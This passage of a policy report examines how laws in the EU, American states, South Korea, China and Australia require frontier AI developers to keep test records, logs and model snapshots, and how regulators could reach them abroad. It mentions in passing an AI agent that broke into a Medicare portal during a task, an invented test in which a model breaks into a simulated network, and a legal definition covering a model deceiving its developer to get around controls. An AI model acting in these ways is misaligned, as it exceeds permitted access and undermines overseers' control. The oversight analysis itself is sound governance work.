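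The developer would update this information after any significant change in use, and at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues suggest a public summary, with sensitive details going only to regulators and trusted evaluators. They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports without access to the models.

Detailed records would make verification easier. A developer can't support a claim that humans reviewed 80 per cent of changes unless it has logged each change and its reviewer. Records of AI use inside the company also matter because safeguards may be weaker there, as they were for the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

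### How much storage this takes

The three main kinds of record differ greatly in size. The estimates below cover text only, without compression or backup copies. They assume four bytes per token, because an English token averages about four characters. A parameter is one of the model's weights.

| Record | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of a large test | 5,000 runs of 200,000 tokens, at 4 bytes a token | 4 gigabytes |
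| One model snapshot | 1 trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes |
| Usage logs of a busy service | 1 trillion tokens a day for 180 days, at 4 bytes a token | 720 terabytes |

The first estimate could be far too low for the longest tests. Mohl and colleagues report that evaluation runs can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. At that length, 5,000 runs would fill 2 to 20 terabytes, although they could need less space because token counts for agents may count the same text each time the model rereads it.

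Even so, a frontier developer could easily afford to store all this. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, one copy of the usage logs would cost about $14,400 a month, the snapshot $40, and the 4 gigabytes of transcripts eight cents. The logs would be less than 2 per cent of the 50 petabytes that OpenAI searched for misbehaving agents. Searching and protecting the data would probably cost much more than storing it.

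Developers should keep test transcripts in full, and for years. The transcripts take little space, seldom involve customers, and may matter long after the test. OpenAI's review of its agent tests, for example, goes back to November 2025.

Keeping usage logs in full is harder to justify, because they contain so many private conversations. A developer could instead keep a random sample. If conversations average 2,000 tokens, the service in the table handles 500 million of them a day. Keeping one in a thousand would leave 500,000 a day, or 0.72 terabytes over 180 days. By the rule of three, six days of that sample would give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. But the sample would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the conversation that led to an incident.

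A sensible rule would have the developer keep complete logs for a limited period, a small random sample for longer, and any session linked to a suspected incident until investigators had finished with it. The developer has to keep the complete logs for longer than incidents usually take to come to light, which was almost eight weeks for the Medicare intrusion. It could keep logs of an agent's actions, such as which servers it contacted, for longer than the text of conversations, because they are generally smaller and less personal.

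The developer should delete records only on a fixed schedule, and should note what it deleted, when, and under which rule. Otherwise an inspector who finds a gap can't tell routine deletion from concealment.

### Could someone else repeat the test?

A law could require developers to record enough detail about a test for a third party to replicate it. New York's RAISE Act contained such a standard when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), though lawmakers had already agreed to amend the act. The standard is attractive because it covers every detail needed for replication, including those the law doesn't list, such as the tools or the token limit.

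Replication has to mean getting a compatible rate rather than identical transcripts, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Six break-ins in forty attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 6 and 30 per cent, so a second team that counted ten would not have contradicted the first. The inspector who got fifteen used better tools, so she was running a different test. Her result would suggest that the developer hadn't tried hard enough, even if it had counted correctly.

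Replication requires preserved weights for some checks but not others. The third party can grade the old transcripts again without the model. She can also run the written procedure on another model to see whether the instructions are complete and the test works. But she can't check whether the original model broke in about 15 per cent of the time unless someone can still run that model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication, because the test may involve private versions of the model, scaffolding or tasks. In their paper on outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues likewise stress continued access to the same model after newer versions have replaced it.

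If a law only requires "sufficient detail", a developer could argue that it has described the test fully and may delete the model. If the purpose is to let someone check the result, the better reading is that the developer must also keep a snapshot of the model, but legislators should say so explicitly. The developer could store the weights itself and run them when an inspector asks.

To repeat a test, the developer would need the weights, the software that runs them, the filters, the simulated network and any model that graded the results. Websites change, so a test that used the live internet may be impossible to repeat exactly. The developer should therefore save the pages that the agent fetched. Running an old model takes far more hardware than storing it. A two-terabyte snapshot would need at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. The developer would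 also have to keep the old software working on newer machines.

The strongest objection to keeping snapshots is that someone could steal them, and the versions that developers test without safeguards may be the most dangerous. Keeping encrypted copies on disconnected machines would reduce that risk but not remove it. A law can also limit the number of copies by covering only the versions that the developer released, used internally for privileged work, or relied on in a safety decision. The developer could then delete the many intermediate versions that training produces. Fifty of the required snapshots would take 100 terabytes.

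## Which laws require records today?

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 requires a developer to keep the complete test file described above, with its transcripts, discarded runs and runnable snapshot. The EU comes closest for frontier models, largely through a voluntary code. American states require developers to publish summaries of their safety work and to keep any text they redact. New York enacted a duty to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to replicate the tests, but it replaced that law about three months later.

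The three American state laws below define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

| Law and status | Who must keep records | What they must keep | For how long | Which officials may see it |
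|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems. Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of AI for listed sensitive uses or in certain regulated products | Technical documentation, including test logs; automatic logs | Documentation 10 years; logs at least 6 months | National authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models. In force since 2 August 2025 | Providers that place a model on the EU market | Technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, also evaluation results and incident records | The act sets no period for the provider | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
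| EU Code of Practice. Voluntary | Developers that sign it | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards; incident records | 10 years; 5 years for incidents | AI Office |
| California SB 53. In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years | The act gives no express right of access |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025. Replaced in March 2026 | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Full safety protocol; test records detailed enough to replicate | Deployment plus 5 years | Two state bodies could see the protocol; no express right to the test records |
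| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026. Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years | The act gives no express right of access |
| Illinois SB 315. Enacted; first filings from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers; large ones for audits | Redacted information; full audit report | 5 years; deployment plus 5 years for the audit report | Two state bodies receive a redacted audit report |
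| South Korea's AI Basic Act. In force since 22 January 2026 | Operators of "high-impact" AI | Documents showing their safety measures | The act sets no period | Science ministry |
| China's rules on generative AI. In force since August 2023, with labelling rules since September 2025 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Records of illegal use; logs of requests for unlabelled content | At least 6 months for the unlabelled-content logs | Regulators, during inspections |
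| Australian AI Standards. Proposed | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Not settled | Not settled | A new regulator |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's most detailed record-keeping rules cover particular uses of AI, such as in software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. They do not apply yet because a 2026 amending law, known as the Omnibus, postponed them to the dates in the table.

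Article 11 of the AI Act will require the provider to write technical documentation before it puts a system on the market, and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the required contents, which include the testing procedures, the measures of accuracy, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Under Article 18, the provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The maker of a recruitment tool launched in 2028 would have to keep its signed test reports until 2038.

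Article 12 requires the system itself to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For most systems, the article states what the log is for, such as spotting dangerous situations, and lets the provider decide exactly what to record. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which images produced a match, and who checked the result.

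Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. If a hospital runs a diagnostic system on its own machines, the logs may never reach the provider. The hospital then has a parallel duty to keep them.

These rules will affect frontier developers mainly through their customers. According to the European Commission, a developer whose general-purpose model is built into another company's high-risk system must cooperate with that company, for example by supplying information. A developer that builds a high-risk system from its own model must follow the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Otherwise, the statutory duty to keep signed test logs will apply to the maker of a recruitment tool but not to the developer of the far more capable model inside it.

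### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires developers to document each model and give the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must include, such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters, where its training data came from, and how much computing and energy its training used.

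For a model with systemic risk, the developer must add a detailed description of its evaluations, including their results, criteria and methods, and of any adversarial testing. Article 55 separately requires the developer to track, document and report serious incidents. In the invented case of the simulated network, the developer would have to describe the test and disclose the six break-ins, but the annex does not mention transcripts.

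Article 53 of the act also doesn't specify how long a developer must keep the file. Article 54 sets a ten-year period, but only for the copy held by a foreign developer's authorised representative. A developer based in the EU doesn't need a representative, so the act sets no retention period for its file.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills much of that gap for the developers that sign it. They promise to keep their model documentation, including superseded versions, for ten years after the model reaches the market. They also promise to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for the same period, and records of serious incidents for at least five years.

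The code also gives the AI Office a small amount of raw evidence. When a signatory reports on a model's systemic risks, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply more if the office asks. In the invented case, there would be a 42 per cent chance that none of five transcripts drawn at random from the forty showed a break-in. Asking for more would help only if the developer still had the other thirty-five. The ten-year promise covers descriptions of evaluations, and the code sets no separate period for keeping transcripts.

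Signing is optional. A developer that doesn't sign can demonstrate compliance in other ways, and the European Commission expects its measures to be adequate, effective and proportionate. The developer could argue that keeping records for five years, or three, is adequate, and the act contains no number that would settle the dispute.

Developers don't have to prepare the documentation file for a model released under a free and open-source licence if they publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. Models with systemic risk get no such exemption. The exemption makes sense for snapshots, because anyone can store a copy of published weights, but less sense for test records, because nobody can tell from the weights what the developer tested or found.

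A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider too. It should then document only the modification, and it can add this documentation to the original file. That keeps the burden low for a small firm, but an investigator may have to piece together a model's history from several companies' files.

### California's redaction rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. Smaller frontier developers publish a much less detailed report, covering matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

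The duty to keep information comes from a clause on redaction. A developer may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". The clause doesn't specify when the five years begin.

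This covers much less than a test file. If the developer in the invented case writes "moderate" in its report and redacts the next sentence, which reports the six break-ins, it must keep that sentence. But it has nothing to keep if it leaves the number out of the report, because it hasn't redacted anything. The clause doesn't cover the forty transcripts in either case. A developer can therefore reduce what it must keep by writing a vaguer report.

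Other parts of the law give developers indirect reasons to keep more records. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, so it would break the law by deleting test transcripts it had promised there to store. But the company writes the framework, and can change that promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company accused of making such a statement would want its test records as a defence, but the careless developer described earlier would have a reason not to keep records, since they would hurt it.

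Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The act has no separate rule for keeping the full assessment.

### How New York dropped its test-record duty

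New York's RAISE Act went through several versions, and people still apply descriptions of one version to another. The history is easiest to follow by reading the text of each version.

An early version of a bill that the New York State Senate considered in June 2025 would have required large developers to record the tests and results used in "any assessment of the frontier model", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and keep the full audit report for the same period.

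Legislators soon narrowed the bill. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, a record of the bill's progress, dates that version to 3 June and its replacement to 9 June. Both houses passed the replacement on 12 June. The copy in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) contains no audit requirement and limits the duty on test records to assessments required by the act or the developer's own safety protocol. If engineers ran an extra hacking test out of curiosity and got an alarming result, the first version would have covered it, but the replacement would have done so only if the test was part of a required assessment.

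Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second version on 19 December 2025. It did not require annual independent audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that an earlier amendment had removed that requirement. In January 2026, National Law Review incorrectly reported that the signed statute required the audits, and said it was unclear whether a planned amendment would keep them.

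The signed act included the duty to keep replicable test records, which made it the strongest American rule on the subject. But a developer had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", and the act did not mention transcripts or model snapshots. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could get the full safety protocol on request, but the act gave them no express right to see the test records. They would have needed another legal route to get those, such as a lawsuit.

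Hochul had already agreed with legislators to change the act. When she signed it, she objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the amending bill, S8828, in January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

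S8828, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals and replaces the entire earlier article, which included a duty to keep replicable test records. The new article contains no duty to record tests or to let others replicate them. The explicit retention duty that remains is California's requirement to keep unredacted information for five years.

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law and eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists it as in force from that day. On a literal reading, the test-record duty therefore applied for eight days to any large developer that deployed a frontier model in New York. S8828 then moved the start to 1 January 2027, when the new article also takes effect, so the old duty will not come back.

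### What else the amendment changed

The amendment changed three definitions that affect which records exist. The signed act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amended act applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The well-funded laboratory with few customers, mentioned earlier as a problem for revenue thresholds, would have been fully covered under the December version but will now have only the lighter duties.

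The signed act also counted a company's own use of a frontier model as deployment, unless the use was for purposes such as training or evaluation. Under the new text, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. Transparency reports are required only for deployed models, so a company doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only for its own work. A large frontier developer must still publish a framework that covers internal use.

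The third change affects which incidents developers must report. The signed act required them to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. An agent that broke into a government website while looking up spending figures, as in the Medicare case, might well have met that test. The new definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

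New York's amended RAISE Act is close to California's law but not identical. The wording of the framework duties differs slightly, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two laws' framework and transparency duties as identical. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's regulator must also agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the quarterly default, while California lets developers specify their own.

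New York's regulator also has broader power to add duties later. The state's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the act. DWT notes that California's law gives its agency no comparably broad power. The New York office may consider further "reporting or publication requirements", including for information after an incident. It could probably require developers to report the tests relevant to a serious incident. A general duty to store every test transcript would be harder to justify, because the legislature has just repealed a similar duty.

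Another New York bill, S10373, printed in May (New York State Senate, 2026), would bring back outside checks by requiring large frontier developers to hire a verifier every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The verifier could see the unredacted versions of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the job. The developer would have to keep the verifier's report for at least five years and let the state inspect it in full. The bill would not restore the duty to keep the underlying tests.

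### Illinois and the federal proposals

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026 and includes an audit duty much like the one New York had dropped. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely following the other two states' definitions and thresholds. Large frontier developers will send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

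Illinois requires large developers to file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of each audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden reads this as the life of the model plus five years. That reading is more natural, because if "a frontier model" meant any frontier model, a company that always had one on the market could never discard a report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy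 to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

This is the longest retention period in the three state laws enacted so far, but it applies to the auditor's report, which must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. It doesn't by itself require the developer to keep the test files that the auditor read. An official in 2032 might learn from an audit report that a hacking test took place, then find that the transcripts no longer exist.

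The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is only a proposal in Congress and imposes no duties. Federal action could weaken the state laws. DWT reports that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that his later policy framework calls for a federal law to override them. Neither document repeals a state law. The National Law Review article notes that New York's act remains enforceable unless a federal court blocks it or strikes it down, so developers can't safely postpone their preparations.

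### South Korea, China and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, to prepare and keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. The act leaves details such as how many years to keep them to government rules. Developers of models above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can demand material and inspect a company's premises if it suspects a breach.

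A Korean official can therefore obtain the results of a frontier developer's risk work without first knowing that a particular test exists. But the duty to keep supporting documents depends on the model's use, not its capability, so it could exclude a model that is large enough to need a risk assessment but has no high-impact use.

China's rules focus on AI services and how people use them. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, keep the relevant records and report the matter. Providers must also cooperate with inspections. If asked, they must give inspectors technical and data support and explain the source, scale and types of their training data, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work.

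Since September 2025, separate Chinese labelling rules have normally required a visible mark on AI-generated content. A provider may supply an unmarked file if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a log of the request for at least six months. The log helps officials trace an unlabelled image to the person who requested it, but would be little help in judging whether the model could break into a network.

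The inspection clause formally gives Chinese regulators wide access, but it doesn't require developers to create a detailed test record in advance. The Interim Measures also exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover models that a laboratory uses only internally.

Australia has announced standards, but no bill has followed so far. Its plan of 10 November 2026 would require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly. Piper Alderman stressed on 2 December that the parliamentary committee's recommendations do not themselves change the law.

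Neither of the two announced duties requires companies to keep records, though each would work badly without such a requirement. The committee's most direct suggestion on records concerns copyright. It proposed that companies training models in Australia could "disclose, summarise or keep auditable records" of their training data. How much detail they would need to give and who could see it are undecided. The proposal would not cover companies that train their models only overseas. A list of training data also would not have helped anyone investigate the Medicare breach.

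### What falls outside the laws

The largest gap concerns models that developers use only internally. The American states receive summaries of any assessments of internal-use risk, and a large developer's framework must describe how it assesses that risk. But officials don't see the logs or tests behind the summaries. The retention clause covers redactions from published documents, so it doesn't apply to an internal assessment that is never published.

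The EU's AI Act may go further in some cases. If a developer builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, the Act can treat the model as being on the market. There is an exception for purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but under the European Commission's guidance, it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A frontier developer running an unreleased model in its Paris office might therefore have to document it. The exception comes from a recital, an explanatory passage before the operative articles, so a developer could contest its scope. The rule would be harder to apply if the same model ran only in California, because the Act concerns the EU market.

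The laws can also miss tests of abandoned models. State laws require a transparency report only when the developer deploys a model. If a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release, outsiders may never learn why, even though the test behind that decision could be the most useful one it ran all year. Similarly, the AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The European Commission, however, reads the documentation duty as covering training and testing of models that the developer intends to sell. It also requires developers to notify it within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold, or after they learn that it will. The Commission may therefore know about a model before its release, but a developer that never releases the model could argue that it doesn't have to provide documentation.

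Computing thresholds exclude some models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below the one in California, New York and Illinois. New York's act, as first signed, also covered smaller models produced by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The new version doesn't mention distillation, so a distilled model is covered only if it meets the general threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the state's definitions need updating.

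The state laws also do not expressly require developers to keep usage logs or a history of the system prompts, filters and tools used in a deployed system. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. A prompt change like the one that altered Grok's behaviour in May 2025 does not modify the model itself, so the company could reasonably conclude that no report was due. Investigators would then depend on whatever change log the company had chosen to keep.

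Few countries have filled these gaps in other ways. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information from 24 countries up to 31 August 2026. It found that their institutions were generally better prepared than their arrangements for testing, verification or accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study did not count record-keeping laws, so it can't show how many countries require a test file.

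California's act and New York's amended act require developers to keep unredacted information for five years, but neither specifies where, so a company could comply by keeping a single copy on a server abroad.

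## Should records be kept within the regulator's own country?

An official with a court order can enter an office in her own country, copy its files and question its staff. She can't do this abroad without the other government's consent. If the only copy of a test file is on a foreign server, she has to ask the developer for it or ask the foreign government for help.

The EU and South Korea both have AI laws that apply to foreign companies, but neither law lets an inspector enter a building in San Francisco. According to the European Commission, the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users.

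The obstacle to obtaining records from abroad is legal, because most records can be sent quickly. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the 4 gigabytes of test transcripts estimated earlier would take about three seconds to send, and a two-terabyte model snapshot would take less than half an hour. Only the usage logs of a busy service would be slow to send, with six months of logs taking almost a week.

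A government's legal power over a company can matter more than where the company stores its data. *The NSA sounds the alarm on encryption* (2026), a news digest from the Australian think tank ASPI, notes that the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities seek information that US-based companies hold abroad. An American developer therefore can't put its records beyond the US government's reach by moving them to Seoul. Other governments don't have this legal power over the developer and have to establish it.

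They have four main options. The table compares them, though its entries are judgements, since no government has tried all four on AI developers.

| Design | Speed of access | If the developer refuses or leaves | Cost | Security | Trade law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records on local servers | Hours, if someone in the country holds the key | Existing records survive | Low for test files, high for duplicate usage logs | A full extra copy in each country | Many agreements restrict it |
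| Local representative with a copy | Days | The copy survives if someone has a duty to keep it | A fee and a small file | A small extra copy in each country or bloc | Usually acceptable if an outside firm can do the job |
| Duty to produce records by a deadline | Days or weeks, as the law provides | Nothing is within reach | Lowest | No extra copy until a request | Best fit |
| Sealed deposit with a third party | Days if the condition for opening is clear, months if it is disputed | Deposited records survive | Moderate | An encrypted extra copy | Mostly acceptable, unless it includes source code |

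For most records, a duty to produce them is the best choice. It should be backed up by a small sealed deposit containing the files that would matter most if the developer stopped cooperating.

### Local servers

None of the AI laws compared in the previous section requires a developer to keep its test records on local servers. India has imposed a similar requirement on payment companies. In April 2018 its central bank told them to store their payment data only in India, so that supervisors would have unfettered access. In July 2021 the bank barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India for failing to comply, and it lifted the ban in June 2022.

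The Indian rule worked because Mastercard wanted Indian customers. A regulator that can bar a company from its market could use the same threat to make that company send records from abroad, so the case is weaker evidence for local storage than it seems. The advantage of a local server is that the records remain in the country after the company leaves the market.

Even if records are stored in the regulator's country, officials may not be able to read them. Companies normally encrypt sensitive files, and a regulator that seized the server would get unreadable data if the only people with the key worked abroad. A local storage law would also have to require that someone in the country hold the key.

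The cost of keeping copies in each country depends on the type of record. At the earlier price of $20 per terabyte a month, duplicating the test transcripts in 30 countries would cost $2.40 a month, while duplicating the usage logs would cost $432,000. Each country could instead ask only for its own users' logs, which would add little to the total cost. Test transcripts can't be divided this way, because a hacking test matters equally to every country where the model is available.

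### The EU's authorised representative

The EU already requires local representatives in several other fields, including data protection, online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices (Friedl, 2025). Article 54 of the AI Act extends the practice to general-purpose models. Before putting such a model on the EU market, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative established in the EU, using a written mandate that sets out the representative's tasks and powers. The AI Office can ask for a copy of the mandate, according to the text of the article reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

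The mandate must give the representative the power to:

- check that the developer has written the required technical documentation and met its other duties for general-purpose models;
- keep a copy of that documentation, with the developer's contact details, available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market;
- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information it needs to judge compliance;
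- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model, including when another company has built it into a product.

Authorities may also address the representative instead of the developer on any compliance question. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests of August 2026 showed the office expected developers to have appointed a representative. His firm sells representation, so he has an interest in saying this, but the act leaves little doubt about the duty. The open-source exemption described earlier applies here too.

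In the invented network test, a representative in Dublin would hold a description of the test and its result. Article 54 would not require it to hold the forty transcripts, the model snapshot, the users' conversations or the history of the system prompt. A reasoned request can cover more than the stored file, but the representative would have to get anything else from the developer and could not supply it if the developer refused.

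The duty to provide logs is less clear for general-purpose models. Article 22 will require representatives for high-risk systems to give authorities access to automatically generated logs that the provider controls. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) mentions logs for general-purpose models too, but Article 54 does not. If the developer had kept logs, the AI Office might still obtain them as information it needs to judge compliance.

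A representative must end its mandate if it believes, or has reason to believe, that the developer is breaking the act. *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models* explains that it must then immediately tell the AI Office that it has resigned and why. Suppose the Dublin firm learns that its client left ten embarrassing runs out of the documentation. Its resignation would alert the office, and the developer would need a new representative to keep selling the model lawfully.

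The rule has two weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the representative, which could lose a client by scrutinizing the developer too closely. Article 54 also does not specify what happens to the stored copy when the mandate ends, so the copy may be unavailable when the AI Office needs it. Lawmakers could fix the second weakness by requiring a departing representative to give its copy to the AI Office.

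The EU has imposed stronger duties elsewhere. Under its medical devices regulation, a foreign manufacturer's representative can be liable alongside it for a defective device if the manufacturer has neglected its duties. The AI Act provides fines for the representatives of providers of high-risk systems, but its fines for general-purpose models apply to the developer.

### South Korea's domestic representative

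South Korea's version, in Article 36 of its AI Basic Act, covers only larger foreign companies. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, sets out the conditions, any one of which is enough:

- revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or about $662 million at the rate used in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won, or $6.6 million, from AI services;
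- an average of at least a million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the year;
- an earlier fine for disobeying a government order to stop or correct a breach.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that stricter oversight of foreign firms should depend on how the government has classified their systems, rather than on revenue and user numbers. Its criticism of the thresholds is fair, since size is a weak guide to danger. But a representative's main job is to connect a company to the government, and officials need that connection most with companies that have many Korean users.

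The representative submits the results of a frontier developer's safety measures, asks the science ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and supports the safety work required for high-impact systems, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. It doesn't have to keep a copy of the test file. If it breaks the law while doing these tasks, the law treats the breach as the developer's own.

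Before the act took effect, 곽 (2026), in *쿠팡처럼 외국 빅테크만 빠져나갈라… AI기본법 역차별 우려*, reported predictions that representatives would be little more than a contact point for headquarters. The lawyer's column argues that they do more, because they must check documents. Early evidence gives some support to the predictions. According to the DigitalToday reporter Son, Anthropic appointed its Korean subsidiary as its representative, but the individual it named was a legal executive at its headquarters. Korean officials can therefore write to a local company, but the person who can answer them may be in California.

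By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the act took effect, Anthropic was the only foreign developer to have completed the process. The ZDNet Korea reporter 이 (2026) found in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* that Google was correcting its filing and OpenAI had not finished. The fine for failing to appoint anyone is 20 million won (about $13,000), whether it is the first offence or the third, and the ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year. An official told Son that companies worried less about the fine than about how obeying Korean law might affect their contracts and their position under international law. The companies were still working out how much authority a representative should have.

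A bill from May 2026 would require foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to give it priority when choosing their representative, and to name a contact person whom officials can always reach. Those changes would make the representative easier to find, but the law would still need to require document storage for officials to have access to records after a developer left Korea.

### Production on demand and sealed deposits

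A duty to produce records lets the developer store them where it prefers but requires it to deliver them by a deadline, which should vary with the type of record. A developer could reasonably supply an index of its tests within a day and a complete test file within a week, while officials might examine bulk logs where they are stored. The regulator can also request a randomly chosen file before anything has gone wrong, to check whether the developer can find its own records.

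This design fails if the developer ignores the request, and a fine then works only if the regulator can collect it. Some governments have stronger tools for national security. Australia's domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, told a parliamentary committee that it can apply for international production orders, which might help it get data from overseas AI companies, according to ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026). A safety regulator would need its own power. Piper Alderman reports that Australia's parliamentary committee on AI suggested instead that developers that train models offshore could meet the proposed requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

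A sealed deposit lets the regulator obtain a developer's test file even if the developer refuses to hand it over. The developer encrypts the file when it releases the model and gives the encrypted copy to an independent depositary, which cannot read it. The law lists the events that allow the regulator to open it, such as a missed deadline for producing records, the developer's insolvency, or its withdrawal from the market. Officials can quickly check whether any of these has happened. A vaguer condition, such as "reasonable suspicion of a breach", would probably lead to a court case before anyone saw the file.

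The developer must not be able to block the opening by withholding the key. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key into pieces so that any chosen number of them can rebuild it. Suppose five bodies, including the regulator, a court and the depositary, hold one piece each, and any three can open the file together. The developer can't block the opening even if it holds one of the pieces. If each piece independently had a 10 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance of at least three being stolen would be under 1 per cent.

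Patent law has a working precedent for depositing sensitive material. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, an inventor who can't fully describe a micro-organism on paper deposits a sample with a recognised institution. Every member country accepts that one deposit, and the institution must store the sample for at least 30 years. AI regulators could likewise agree to accept records held by one depositary, so developers wouldn't need to deposit them in each country. The depositary would have to be somewhere the developer's home government couldn't order it to withhold the records.

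### What trade agreements allow

Many trade agreements forbid governments from forcing foreign companies to store data locally. The CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Australia, Canada and the UK, and the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, do this in almost the same words (Articles 14.13 and 19.12, respectively). A member may not require a company from another member to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition for doing business there.

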